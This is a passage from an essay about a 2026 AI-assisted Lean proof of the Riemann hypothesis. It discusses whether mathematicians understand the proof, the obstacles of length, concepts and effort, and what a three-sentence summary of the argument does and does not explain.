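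Some mathematicians are more hopeful. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) disagrees with Brian Conrad, who told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof its author did not fully understand. Persiflage thinks Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. He compares Alpöge to someone who found a book in a vast library and took it off the shelf, although he later accepted that this gives Alpöge too little credit. In his view, everyone can now try to read the book, and "the work on RH can begin".

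Under that post, a commenter points out that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, yet mathematicians accept it. That proof runs to thousands of pages by many authors. The comparison is more relevant to whether a proof is certain than to whether it is understood, because each part had an author who understood it, so mathematicians as a group could explain far more than any one of them. In November 2026, no group of mathematicians understood the Riemann proof in this way.

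The disagreement is largely about timing. De Toffoli and Duede describe what the longer proof gave people when it appeared, and Persiflage describes what it may give them later. Calling it an "empty triumph" a few days after the announcement was premature, given how quickly experts had digested the quasi-Riemann proof. But it would also be premature to assume that they will digest the longer proof too.

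### Length, concepts or effort

Length was the most obvious obstacle and the easiest to reduce. The code shrank by more than 99% in five days. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, which would be much shorter than the classification. The estimate could be far off, because it takes the number of lines per page from the 250,000-page document.

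Kolmogorov complexity does not help measure the obstacle, for the same reason it does not help with perfect play in Go. A fairly short program could check every possible Lean proof in order of length and print the first one that proved the hypothesis, but no real computer could finish the search.

A more serious obstacle is how many subjects a reader has to know. Hardly anyone is familiar with all the ideas in the Riemann proof, though nearly every one may be familiar to someone. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador, a neuroscientist who also wrote the Transmitter essay on understanding, used software to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The steps of the Riemann proof were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than in any of the other proofs, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields. Zador warns that the sorting was automatic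 and relied on the names of files and results. Some of the spread may also come from tools that had to be built within the code. Still, the result fits Tao's (2026) comment on the first day, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that the proof seemed to draw on the full power of modern work in several areas.

Alpöge thinks mathematicians also lack the right concepts. McBurnett reports that he takes every real difficulty as a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". This is consistent with Zador's report that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, because a proof can use only known ideas and still be long if nobody has defined the idea that would shorten it. Before anyone defined "prime", every statement about primes would have had to spell out the definition. If Alpöge is right, somebody will eventually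 find a definition that makes several of Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses follow from one fact. If no definition unites them, the proof will be more like that of the four-colour theorem, where decades of work shortened the list of cases but did not replace it.

The remaining obstacle is effort, which depends partly on what mathematicians get credit for. Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in 2026 that mathematicians should value being first less and "proof digestion" more, by which he means explaining results, checking them, and finding for each one "its right proof rather than its first proof". In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as universities have given it for a new proof. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem already has a duty to say which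 steps are new and which are well known. She criticises OpenAI for releasing hundreds of results in October without doing this properly.

AI can do some of the explaining, but Tao calls its record "decidedly mixed" because it spends too long on trivial points and too little on the interesting ones. The opening of the 250,000-page document, for example, dwells on trivial points. Extending a method to new cases is normally a sign of understanding, but when AI systems do much of the work, it may be weak evidence that any person understands the method. Within ten days, for example, a company called Axiom had extended Alpöge's method to zeta functions for whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems.

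### What a three-sentence summary explains

The summary in the illustrated guide has one hard step and two easier ones. The hard step limits how far certain sums over the primes can rise above their expected values. Over some stretches of numbers, arbitrarily far out, the excess at x is never much more than √x. In the second step, a zero with real part 0.6 would make the sums rise by about x^0.6. At a trillion, √x is a million and x^0.6 is about 16 million, so the limit rules out such a zero. The same argument rules out any other real part above ½. Finally, zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line at ½. A zero to the left of the line would need a partner to the right, where there are none, so every zero lies on the line.

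Someone who follows this can use it to work out that if the first step gave a limit of only x^0.9, the rest of the argument would still exclude zeros with real parts above 0.9, a form of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. She understands why the original limit implies the Riemann hypothesis and could rebuild that part from its main idea, as a logician rebuilds a soundness proof, but she has no idea why the limit holds.

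Alpöge's note offers an analogy with Stepanov's method, which limits how many points there can be on certain curves. The method uses a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each point, there are at most 100 points. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. Maier explains that Claude's decisive idea was to imitate the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, which are a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to a million, the chain would have about a thousand links.

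A specialist who has worked with theta lifts may be able to start reconstructing the first step from this sentence. Most people will get a picture of the strategy and the names of some tools. How much a reader understands from the sentence therefore depends on what they can already do with the words in it.

One way to test whether a reader understands the proof is to ask where it would fail for a similar function for which the theorem is false. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn combined two Dirichlet L-functions to construct a function whose zeros have the same mirror symmetry as those of zeta but do not all lie on the line. Alpöge's theorem covers each of the two L-functions separately. A reader of the three-sentence summary can see that the last step also works for the combined function, so the proof must fail earlier. She might suspect the first step, because zeta is a product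 with one factor for each prime and the combined function is not. She would have to understand the part that the summary leaves out to say which step in the chain of theta lifts would fail, and why.
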